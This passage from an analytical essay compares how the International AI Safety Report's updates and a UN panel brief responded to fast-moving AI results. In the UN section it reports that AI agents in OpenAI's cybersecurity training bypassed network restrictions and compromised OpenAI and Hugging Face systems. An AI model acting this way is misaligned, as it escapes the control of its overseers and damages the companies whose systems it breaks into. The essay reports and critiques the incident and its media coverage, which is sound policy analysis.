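The First Key Update had much broader support than the note. It had two lead writers, a writing group of 16 and 23 senior advisers, and the Expert Advisory Panel gave technical feedback. It lists no reviewers from companies or civil society organisations, although 33 such organisations had commented on the full report. Leaving out that round of comments probably saved time.

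The evidence was better too. The writers marked company sources with asterisks, which the chart in the note lacked. They could also compare test scores with research on whether the tests were reliable. One study they cite found that models' output had up to 35% word-for-word overlap with problems from SWE-bench Verified, a sign that the models had memorised some of them. Bengio had far less such research to draw on in January.

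The Key Update was much slower, however, coming out about ten months after the o3 announcement, when public models had already matched several of o3's December scores. Some of its figures were from August, so even this short report was partly about two months out of date, roughly as far behind as the full report had been. If Bengio had relied on a Key Update instead of the note, the delegates in Paris would have learned nothing about o3 from him.

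The timing of the updates also had little to do with when results appeared. No update came out in the first nine months of 2025, although o3 was released and first tested by outsiders in that period. The second update, also backed by the UK Government, followed in November and covered safeguards and risk management, so both appeared in the last few months before the next full report. This timing suits a review of the past year, but it's a poor way to deal with an unexpected result in January. To do that, the team would have needed a rule for when a result is important enough to require an update, and the foreword doesn't give one.

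### The second edition

The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). That was 64 days after its cutoff at the start of December, a gap nine days longer than the first edition's. At the rate assumed earlier, the chance of at least one major result in that period would have been about 48%.

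The table of contents lists no chair's update. In roughly the same place, Bengio and colleagues put a page called "Key developments since the 2025 Report". It summarises the year between the two editions, so it serves a different purpose from the note, which covered the weeks after the cutoff.

The new forecasts and scenarios make the second edition less vulnerable to late results. A test score can become outdated in a day, but a reader can compare a new result with a forecast and judge whether AI is moving faster than expected. Readers still can't learn from a forecast that an important result has already come out, so it would be most useful together with a short note.

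OpenAI, which was not listed as a reviewer of the first edition, was also among the companies that reviewed the second. This gave Bengio's team a channel to the company whose announcement had caused the problem, though a reviewer doesn't have to reveal unpublished results.

### The UN panel's brief on a single incident

The United Nations has since tried a faster format. Its General Assembly set up the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with Bengio as a co-chair. Alongside its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026, the panel announced that it would also publish thematic briefs on "emerging or fast-moving issues".

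The panel published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. It reports that AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions between May and July. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a meeting in May 2027, so without the brief, governments might have waited about ten months for the panel's assessment.

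| | Chair's note | First Key Update | UN brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time after the event | 40 days | About 10 months after o3 was announced | About 2 months |
| Who is behind it | Bengio | A writing team, with advice from the panel | A panel of 40 experts |
| Evidence from outside the companies | ARC Prize's test | Many studies | METR's investigation and wider research |
| Form | Two pages inside a long report | Separate short report | Separate brief, open to revision |

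The brief has two clear advantages as an answer to the problem of January 2025. It is a separate document about one event, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for part of a broader survey. The panel could also use disclosures from both companies and an independent investigation by METR, whereas Bengio had to rely on OpenAI for most of the o3 scores.

The panel also published its brief before the text was final, calling it an "advance unedited version". It plans to post updated versions at the same address, with the earlier ones listed below. Morse and colleagues had proposed similar preliminary drafts. Bengio could likewise have put the note online as a first version and revised it in April, when outsiders tested the released o3.

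Revisions come too late for the first news stories, though. Wright (2026), in *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns*, covered the brief for Gizmodo on the day it came out. Wright reports that the panel thinks any safeguards companies adopt today will soon be obsolete. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), had only left open whether such safeguards would work. Wright also reports that the panel "called for" protected channels for whistleblowers and emergency shutdown measures, although the panel describes these as options and makes no recommendations. Having 40 experts behind a text evidently doesn't prevent the kind of misreading that the note had suffered. The panel was partly to blame, because its press release included the striking claim that the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling".

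The brief also drew sharp criticism within about two weeks. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, asked why the panel had chosen this incident over others. They thought the choice and the focus on loss of control made a company's ordinary failure of security and oversight look like a mystery about AI. They also criticised the panel's lack of openness and called the brief a "dangerous precedent".

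The criticism of the framing is only partly fair. In its press release, the panel does call the neglect of basic cybersecurity practices the "immediate lesson" of the incident, though it treats the agents' behaviour as the more serious concern. Tucker and colleagues make a stronger criticism of the choice of case. Anyone who responds quickly to a single event has to decide which event matters, and that decision already suggests a conclusion. Bengio faced the same problem when he built his note around o3 and gave R1 one sentence. The stated criterion, "emerging or fast-moving issues", is too broad to show whether the panel chose well.
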